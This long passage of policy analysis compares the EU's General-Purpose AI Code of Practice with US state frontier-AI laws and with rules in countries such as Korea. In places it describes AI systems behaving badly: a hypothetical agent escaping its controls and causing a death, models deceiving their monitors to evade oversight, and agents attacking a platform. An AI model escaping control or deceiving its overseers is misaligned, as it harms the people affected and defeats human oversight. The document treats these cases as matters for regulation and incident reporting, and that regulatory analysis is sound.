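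Christoph's February article on Europe's leverage suggests that even the documents could spread under the right conditions. It describes a compliance team that is preparing its first Model Report and can write it either for Europe alone or for regulators in several countries, depending on the relative cost. Without a common structure, Christoph writes, the team could end up preparing five different packages. If the AI Office required a standard summary of how testers had examined the model, an authority in Tokyo or Canberra could use it to decide whether the test met its own threshold.

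This is compatible with his later pessimism. Together, the two articles imply that the documents will stay in Europe unless regulators make them easy to reuse elsewhere. A common format lowers A in the inequality, but a provider has little reason to send even a report that takes little work to an authority that hasn't asked for one.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include the large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are among the European signatories, and IBM, Cohere and ServiceNow have also signed. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list, although Zhipu AI made the Seoul commitments in 2024.

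An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories included a company called Accexible, which no longer appears. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only a handful of companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, so any worldwide effect depends on a minority of the signatories.

Meta is the most important company that has refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, in a post that Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication* reproduces. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also feared that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

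Kaplan had a point about scope, and Slaughter and May also think the EU's codes of practice appear to go further than the Act in many areas. But Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that refusing to sign doesn't release Meta from the law.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its public statement in July 2025 it supported that chapter, described other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. For exporting the Code this is mildly encouraging, since a company that disliked much of the European approach still accepted the chapter on severe risks.

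A company's signature is weak evidence of what it will do outside Europe. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. According to Slaughter and May, providers are under pressure to sign, both from the AI Office and because competitors have signed. A company that signs for those reasons has no particular reason to follow the Code in other countries, such as Brazil.

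### What the public safety policies show

The developers' public safety policies are the most accessible evidence of a worldwide standard. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set risk thresholds for the company's most capable models without distinguishing between markets. Microsoft's and Amazon's policies do the same.

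The timing of these policies complicates the apparent match with Iradukunda's prediction. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the versions in question that April and May, all before the final Code. Meta also published a Frontier AI Framework that February, five months before it refused to sign the Code, so having a worldwide safety policy doesn't depend on signing. Most of these companies had promised such a policy at the Seoul summit.

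A signatory's public policy may also differ from the Framework it gives the AI Office. Because the Code requires so little publication, a signatory could publish a general policy and add European detail in a confidential text. Outsiders comparing the public versions would then see one worldwide standard and miss the stricter terms for Europe.

Changes made after the Code appeared in July 2025 are more informative. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability that could trigger extra safeguards. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, and Google's new rule was not limited to Europe. This may be the closest match between a specific feature of the Code and a later change in a company's worldwide policy.

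This is still weak evidence that the Code caused the addition, because the timing fits several explanations. Google DeepMind presented the addition as the result of its own research on manipulation, which had begun before the Code. The company had also followed the drafting for months, and could have changed its policy in anticipation of the Code or tried to bring the Code closer to its own plans.

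OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own policy, but it must still examine manipulation for the AI Office. If that work stays in its European documents and doesn't affect releases elsewhere, Christoph's two tiers would exist inside a single company. If OpenAI uses the results for every launch, the Code has changed OpenAI's worldwide practice even though its public policy is the same.

The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that companies' references to the Act in their policies are a poor test of the Act's success. A better test, it argues, is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes and hold someone accountable. That standard is demanding for a chapter about preventing disasters, but the article is right to warn against judging success by what companies write in their policies.

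### A worldwide change under a different European rule

Slaughter and May give one example of a company, Anthropic, changing its models or products everywhere because of EU law. The change is apparently its text watermark. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. The details are in a separate code of practice on marking AI content, which has no connection to the Safety and Security chapter.

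Text is hard to watermark. A typical method slightly changes how the model chooses among possible next words, so that a detector can later find a statistical pattern. Anthropic says readers can't notice the effect of its technique. The announcement still angered some users, who objected that a legal requirement was altering the model's answers. Others worried that the watermark would label text as machine-made even if a person wrote it and used AI only for light editing.

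This irritation is part of A, the added cost abroad, in the inequality. Anthropic apparently judged it smaller than the cost of separating European users from the rest. The case shows that the mechanism can work for a frontier developer even when customers outside Europe dislike the result.

But companies had a reason to apply the watermark worldwide that they don't have for the Code. The Act also applies to some providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. Slaughter and May give the example of content generated in the United States, India or China that someone then shares on social media in Europe. Since a company can't control where its text goes, it is safest to mark all of it. Article 55 doesn't create the same incentive, because a company can decide fairly precisely where it offers a model.

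### Late and missing releases in Europe

A company can also avoid the choice between one standard and two by keeping a product out of Europe, at least for a while. Several well-known AI products arrived there late:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information about privacy.
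- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September withheld the multimodal versions from companies and individuals based there.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
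- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU or Britain, and extended it to both at the end of February 2025.

All of these delays began before the Code existed, so it did not cause them. Where the companies or regulators gave a specific reason, it concerned privacy or competition law. Critics who cite such cases against the Code may have a fair complaint, but it is about the combined effect of several European laws.

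The delays show that launches can be divided by region, since each company found it practical to sell in most of the world while keeping a product out of Europe, sometimes for many months. Blocking a region evidently takes less work than making a second model. This weakens the case that the Code's timetable will govern launches everywhere. A signatory that needs another month for its Model Report can release the model in the United States first and in Europe later, and customers outside Europe then get no benefit from the extra month.

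Slaughter and May expect more of this because uncertainty about the reach of the rules on AI output could lead providers to delay features or entire products for European customers. A delay would be easiest to attribute to the Code if a signatory held the model back in every market and cited an unfinished evaluation or an unacceptable risk. A delay only in Europe would suggest that the company saw the problem as legal.

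### What the Code added to existing habits

Estimating what the Code changed requires guessing what the companies would have done without it. Their older policies are the obvious baseline, and Meta provides a rough comparison. Both suggest that the companies would have published frameworks, tested for dangerous capabilities and used some form of staged release anyway.

Meta is an imperfect comparison, though. It must obey Article 55 just as the signatories must, so the difference between them shows at most the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the law behind it. Meta also differs from the others in its business model and its earlier practice of publishing model weights.

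The Code's effect is clearest in the reports to the AI Office, because no company previously sent a European regulator an unredacted account of each model with systemic risk. These reports are also the easiest part to keep in Europe. For the measures that have spread worldwide, such as public frameworks, the Code's contribution is hard to find. This is roughly the pattern the inequality predicts, and it is disappointing for anyone who hoped that signing the Code would be enough to spread the new duties abroad.

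Better evidence of the Code's influence outside Europe would be signatories providing things there that developers did not routinely provide before. For launches outside Europe, a signatory might start giving independent evaluators the version of its models with the fewest safeguards. It might also state a numerical safety margin in its public documents, or send a foreign authority the same random samples of test results that it sends to Brussels. It would be hard to attribute any of these changes to the Seoul commitments.

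Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right model. He finds that the Act's influence abroad better fits "experimentalist governance", in which regulators and companies in several places try out rules, compare results and revise them. The Code's history supports this view. Companies and governments have borrowed from each other for three years, so it may be hard to tell which of them caused a particular practice.

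From 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also places duties on the largest developers, most of which have their headquarters in the state. If one of these companies now publishes a stricter safety policy for all its markets, European and Californian law are both plausible reasons.

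## State laws in the United States that resemble the Code

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Commission published the Code. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill as the first state law specifically for frontier AI, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Like the Code, all three laws require the largest developers to write a safety framework, report on new models and tell the authorities about serious incidents. This resemblance may suggest a de jure Brussels effect, but it alone doesn't prove that American legislators borrowed from Europe.

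### Coverage and start dates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the compute at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois' SB 315 use the same compute and revenue tests.

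Developers with less revenue must still publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report serious incidents. But the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without risking them.

The higher compute threshold also leaves out some companies that matter in Europe. Mistral AI and Cohere have both signed the Code, but they fall below the threshold on the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use.

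Only SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is in force. SB 315 and the final version of the RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a safety framework and an audit only from 1 January 2028. It sets no separate date for reports on new models, so developers apparently have to publish these from 2027, even though part of each report summarises assessments under a framework that the law won't yet require.

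### What developers must publish and file

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

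The laws specify which subjects a company's framework must cover but let the company decide what to say about them. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them. None of the three laws sets a safety margin or a standard for tests. A company could probably write that it uses outside assessors only in rare cases and still comply. But it must then follow its framework, because violating it carries the same penalty as failing to publish one.

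A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Illinois also calls for the summaries to be machine-readable.

State governments receive less information directly from developers than the EU AI Office does under the Code. The main regular filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, normally sent every three months. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, disclose their main owners and share the cost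 of supervision.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents. The New York law has no whistleblower section. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, as California's SB 53 already does, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm briefing, presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California.

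California may offer employees more help in court, since employers there must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they had legitimate, independent reasons for how they treated the employee. An earlier version of Illinois's SB 315 had no equivalent rule.

| | The Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
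| Compute test | Above 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Framework | Unredacted to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Report on each model | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Public summary | Public summary | Public, machine-readable summary |
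| Outside scrutiny | Outside evaluation by default | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach; annual compliance audit |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Staff who raise concerns | Company encourages a culture of challenge | Legal protection and anonymous channel | No section on whistleblowers | Legal protection and anonymous channel |
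| Highest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

European penalties can be much larger than Californian ones. A company with revenue of $500 million could owe $15 million at the European rate of 3%, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, while the Californian figure would still be $1 million.

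### Publication and confidential evidence

Under the Code, developers share a great deal of information with the regulator but may publish very little of it. The state laws rely mostly on public disclosure. Californian officials receive confidential material on internal use and incidents, but otherwise learn little about a newly released model beyond what the developer publishes on its website.

New York could narrow this gap, because its new office may write rules requiring companies to provide more information, including by sending their frameworks directly. In Illinois, an auditor will see unredacted documents, but the company only has to give the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

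Publication lets outside researchers compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. It also gives companies good reason to write vaguely, and the state laws let them remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A confidential Model Report can include the test results that a public summary leaves out, but only the AI Office's staff can check those results.

For companies under both systems, disclosures to the AI Office and to the public could reinforce each other. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company told the AI Office that a risk was serious but told Californians that it was negligible, California's Attorney General could take action against it, provided someone compared the documents.

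### Which disasters count

The state laws use a narrower concept than systemic risk, which they call catastrophic risk. The developer's model must foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
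- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, as well as damage to fundamental rights and gradual harm to society. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

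The state laws' wording on cyberattacks leaves a less obvious gap. In Halden's scenario, a gang used H2 to break into dozens of hospitals. If the gang directed H2 throughout, the attack would not have happened "with no meaningful human oversight", so the risk might fall outside the state definition even if hundreds of patients died. The Code covers cyber offence whether a person or the model directs the attack. For weapons, the state definitions do cover a model that helps people, so the drafters may not have thought through the difference.

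The Code's four listed risks do not specifically include an AI system committing extortion or theft on its own, although a signatory should find that risk in its wider search. In general, the Code covers a broader range of risks, while the state laws are more specific about how much harm a risk must involve to count.

### What the incident rules miss

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules of this kind cover the incidents they should. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, most of them real. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two an alert and three no response. From this exercise and a reading of existing rules, they identified four weaknesses in SB 53 and the AI Act.

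Both laws usually wait for harm. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. (Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly wider definition, which includes property damage. It comes from the whistleblower chapter and doesn't govern reports to the state, so their criticism is stronger than they realised.)

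The exception is a clause covering cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also notes that whether a developer must report anything before harm occurs depends on such a clause.

The laws also consider incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who hadn't consented. One such image might count as a minor incident on the usual scales, but millions do not. EU rules already require banks to add up related computer failures with the same cause, and the paper proposes something similar for AI.

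The third weakness is the thresholds. The AI Act relies on terms such as "serious harm to a person's health", which a developer can't easily measure. SB 53 sets exact numbers, but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below them.

Finally, some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Companies would have to report constantly if a rule covered every such case, but would never report these harms if it covered only distinct incidents. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate and reporting unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses.

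The ten cases tested the paper's own criteria, so they don't show how often SB 53 or the AI Act would have failed. The paper also acknowledges that different assessors could have reached different answers. But anyone can check its criticisms of the legal texts. The Code addresses part of the first criticism, because its five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt.

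### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose Halden is a large frontier developer, H2 is above the 10^26 threshold, and all three state laws apply. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, Halden learns that an H2 agent working for a power company in Lyon has escaped its controls. The agent has wrecked equipment beyond repair, a hospital patient has died in the resulting power cut, and the immediate danger is over.

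The state laws seem to cover the incident even though it happened in France. Each defines critical safety incidents to include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death, and none requires the death to occur in the state. New York's law, for instance, applies if the model operates partly in New York.

| Who receives the report | First report due | What the first report must cover |
|---|---|---|
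| AI Office | Wednesday 8 March | The infrastructure disruption and H2's part in it; for the death alone, Halden would have until 16 March |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description |
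| California Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 21 March | The same four points as in New York |

If a copy of the agent were still loose in another hospital's network, each state law would also require Halden to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the incident happened today, Halden would report only to the AI Office and California.

The Code also requires updates until Halden has resolved the incident, whereas the states allow amended reports but do not require them. The states ask for "a short and plain statement", while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the Code's third draft asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

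Halden's duties would change if the facts were slightly different. If criminals had directed H2 throughout and only one person had died, Halden would have to report to the AI Office just as promptly, but it would probably not have to report to the states, because H2 would not have escaped anyone's control and the harm would be far below the catastrophic threshold. If nobody had been hurt but Halden found that H2 had been deceiving its monitors in everyday use, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, it would have to tell all three states, while the Code would set no separate deadline.

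### Independent auditing

From 2028, SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor must have experience working with frontier safety experts. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

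The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, whereas the Code's outside evaluators test the model itself. The audit is useful because a framework does little if staff ignore it. An auditor could report that Halden ignored its 15-point safety margin, but would have no clear duty to report that 15 points was too small.

California has started by building a supply of AI auditors. Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reports that these organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

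CIO Dive describes a framework for auditing but mentions no duty to commission an audit. An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so neither law is likely to be in effect yet.

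Finding auditors who don't depend on the developers will be difficult. In the summer of 2026 the evaluation organisation METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article on McNerney's site reports that the investigation used a model from the same family that took part in the attack, and about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. This would not obviously break Illinois' rule on financial interests, but it shows how much an auditor may need from the company it is investigating.

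### Did legislators borrow from the Code?

New York's RAISE Act copies language from California's SB 53. SB 53 opens by declaring that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act opens with the same claim about New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's language replaced much of the original text.

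Latham & Watkins describe Illinois's SB 315 as based substantially on the other two laws. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), proposed an "ILCompute" to match CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 53.

There is no comparable evidence of copying from the Code. None of the state laws contains the Code's more distinctive features, such as mandatory work on manipulation, an explicit safety margin or an unredacted report on each model. New York's bill moved further from the Code during negotiations. The original RAISE bill would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. The final law relies mainly on publication and much smaller penalties.

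California's documents suggest that SB 53 had a domestic origin. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traces key parts of the law to the report. The California Senate's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

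Legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the first draft of the Code appeared. The bill required written safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours and annual independent audits, so Illinois was reviving an American idea when it later required audits. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had also proposed third-party audits in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*.

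Sponsors have explained the laws in domestic terms too. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney blamed Washington for being "unable or unwilling" to act, and Pritzker made a similar complaint about Congress and the president. Didech, quoted in the Daily Herald, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them.

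The findings in SB 53 credit the experts' report and say that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They don't mention the EU. New York's findings repeat the point about developers almost word for word. The companies' own policies, which the Seoul commitments had spread more widely, therefore best explain why both the Code and the state laws centre on a framework.

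Some indirect European influence is still plausible. Drafts of the Code were public while the Californian experts were working, and at least one person, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, worked on both, as a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair for the Code's transparency rules. The Code may also have made SB 53 easier to pass, because companies already preparing a Framework for the EU had less reason to oppose a requirement to write one for California. None of this shows that a particular provision came from Europe.

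A visit by American state legislators to Paris and Brussels in December 2025 is weaker evidence. It came after California had passed SB 53. The organisers also saw the best prospects for agreement in children's safety and limits on high-risk AI, not in rules for frontier developers, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* from the Future of Life Institute.

### Could the states influence Europe?

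The state laws now go further than the Code on several points. Illinois requires audits, and the state laws also require public frameworks, regular summaries of internal-use risks and, in two states, faster reporting of deaths caused by loss of control. A future version of the Code could adopt any of these requirements without a new statute, as long as the Commission still considered the Code an adequate way to meet Article 55.

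The state laws may also have some influence in Europe without any change to European rules. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard, because frontier developers offer their models across the country. If a developer uses one framework for all its markets, an auditor working under Illinois law will examine the same rules that protect users in Europe. The AI Office can read the published report and ask the company about any deviations the auditor found.

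No European body has yet copied a provision from an American state, and the first Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. EU legislators also seem to prefer reducing duties at the moment, judging by the Digital Omnibus. If they do decide to add one, annual audits are a reasonable candidate, because a small regulator could use them to check whether companies follow the Frameworks it has on file.

The formal links between the state and EU rules are still weak. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate international standards, so a company could cite the Code in its explanation. All three states also let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but not a foreign one. A company that has sent the AI Office a complete incident report must still report the incident to California and, from 2027, to New York and Illinois.

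## Adoption by countries without frontier developers

Most of the companies that California's SB 53 covers have their headquarters in the state. In most countries, however, hospitals, banks and citizens use frontier models that nobody in the country trains, so a legislature that adopted the Code's practices would be writing rules for foreign companies.

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty "AI middle powers" provision by provision in a working paper from August 2026. They use the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets, rule-makers or participants in international talks. Most of them have written something about general-purpose AI, but very little of it binds the companies that build the models.

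### What the twenty have written down

The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia. A jurisdiction qualified if, according to published estimates, no company based there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026.

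The researchers found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills that had not passed. They split these into 382 provisions, normally one for each section of a document, and sorted them into four areas:

- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
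- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers also recorded 205 cases in which a full search found nothing. They used an AI model, Claude Opus, to help extract most of the provisions, and checked each record against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every country.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas according to the paper's abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion. Taiwan may explain the difference, since it is listed as having evaluation provisions in the summary table but as having none in the text. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

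The gap is widest in evaluation, where 136 provisions call for some kind of test or check and six of them are in binding law. Under 90 of the 136, organisations may assess themselves or are expected to. Most also name a kind of test without specifying what result would count as a pass, a weakness the Code shares.

These figures describe legal texts, and practice can differ a good deal. Counting one provision per section shows where the texts are dense, but not where they are strict. The four areas come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. The sample isn't random, and the team relied on machine-assisted translation for Korean, German, Hebrew and Arabic. To test for one possible distortion, the researchers removed twelve documents that define only generative AI, and the pattern held.

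### Korea's law and its compute threshold

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the survey that has imposed binding rules on developers of large models without EU law requiring it. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* explains that the Framework Act merged 19 bills and that its drafters referred to the EU AI Act. The National Assembly passed the Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

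One set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, which the law defines by use. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment, among others. This resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses, although the Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes that the Act does not ban any type of AI system outright.

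Another set of rules covers "high-performance" AI, meaning the largest models. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems may have to prepare a risk management plan, take measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and report on how they have carried these out. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both sets of rules.

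A Korean presidential decree sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP. Schwab and colleagues explain that the system must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of that compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would normally be classified as having systemic risk in France but would fall outside the Korean category.

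The Korean figure matches California's, which is some evidence that it did not come from Europe. The statute also predates the final Code by seven months. It names none of the catastrophic risks that the Code requires signatories to examine, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might add such a channel for high-performance systems.

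ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* argues that the Korean Act differs in kind from the European one because it combines regulation with industrial promotion and relies more on building trust than on detailed product rules. That seems right for large models, but the Act's treatment of high-impact uses clearly resembles the European approach.

Enforcement has been light so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Choi. The US International Trade Administration reports that the responsible Korean ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. No Korean company has reached 10^26 FLOP, according to the estimates Schwab and colleagues use, so for now the duties on high-performance AI would apply only to foreign models.

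The Code could still influence how Korea applies its law. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy in which the Act and decree set duties, notices specify what companies must document, and non-binding guidelines supply methods and checklists. The guidelines serve much the same purpose as the Code, and officials could add the Code's rules on outside evaluation or safety margins to them without the National Assembly's approval. Officials have also said they may extend the grace period as international standards develop, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

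### Does Korea require developers to evaluate their models?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They say in their abstract that none does, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as such a duty, along with Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

The abstract is probably right that certification is voluntary. In the English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2025), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence", while the titles of the next two articles, on transparency and safety, begin with "Obligation". Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* also reports that the ministry will offer advice and money for certification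 to encourage "voluntary participation".

If Article 30 only supports evaluation, Article 55 is the only provision in the survey that legally obliges a developer to evaluate its model. Korea still goes further than the other non-European countries, because Article 32 obliges operators of high-performance systems to manage risks. A company could hardly do that without some testing, but it would have much more freedom than under the Code to decide who tests and how.

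### Voluntary measures in Japan, Britain and Canada

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes research and use and sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose AI, but found a detailed June 2026 guideline for government bodies that buy generative AI. Under the guideline, suppliers fill in check sheets on testing and conformity, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update.

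That guideline applies only to companies selling to the state. It may influence companies more than its legal status suggests, since a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". It is also one of the easier measures to connect with the Code, because a signatory could use its Model Report to answer many questions about testing.

Britain has focused on expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to defeat their safeguards, and measures human uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The Institute has no statutory mandate, and companies decide which models to submit. The survey lists twelve binding provisions in Britain, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

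In 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Ministers later proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada still has a voluntary code from 2023 for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect another general AI bill, since the government's priority was to help companies commercialise AI.

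The Canadian code is a warning for anyone who wants to export the EU's. Both are voluntary, but the largest American developers signed the EU code, which gives them a recognised way to meet a legal duty. Developers had no equivalent legal duty in Canada.

### Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria

The strictest drafts outside Europe are four bills from countries with small AI industries. All four were still awaiting a vote as of 30 July 2026.

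| Country | Main measure | Would it bind a foreign model developer? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Framework Act and decree, in force | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP and two further tests |
| Japan | Government procurement guideline, in use | Only as a condition of selling to the state |
| Britain | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No |
| Canada | Voluntary code of 2023 | No |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023, in committee | Yes, if it passes |
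| Chile | Bill of 2024, in committee | Yes, if it passes |
| Kenya | Bill of 2026, in committee | Yes, if it passes |
| Nigeria | Bill of 2025, in committee | Yes, if it passes |

Brazil's bill would require providers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but an authority would set the reporting deadline later. Other Brazilian institutions have made binding rules within their own fields, though none of these rules applies to the company that built the model. The council that governs the courts requires audits of impact assessments for judicial AI. It also requires problems caused by generative AI in the courts to be reported within 72 hours. The electoral court regulates the distribution of synthetic campaign material.

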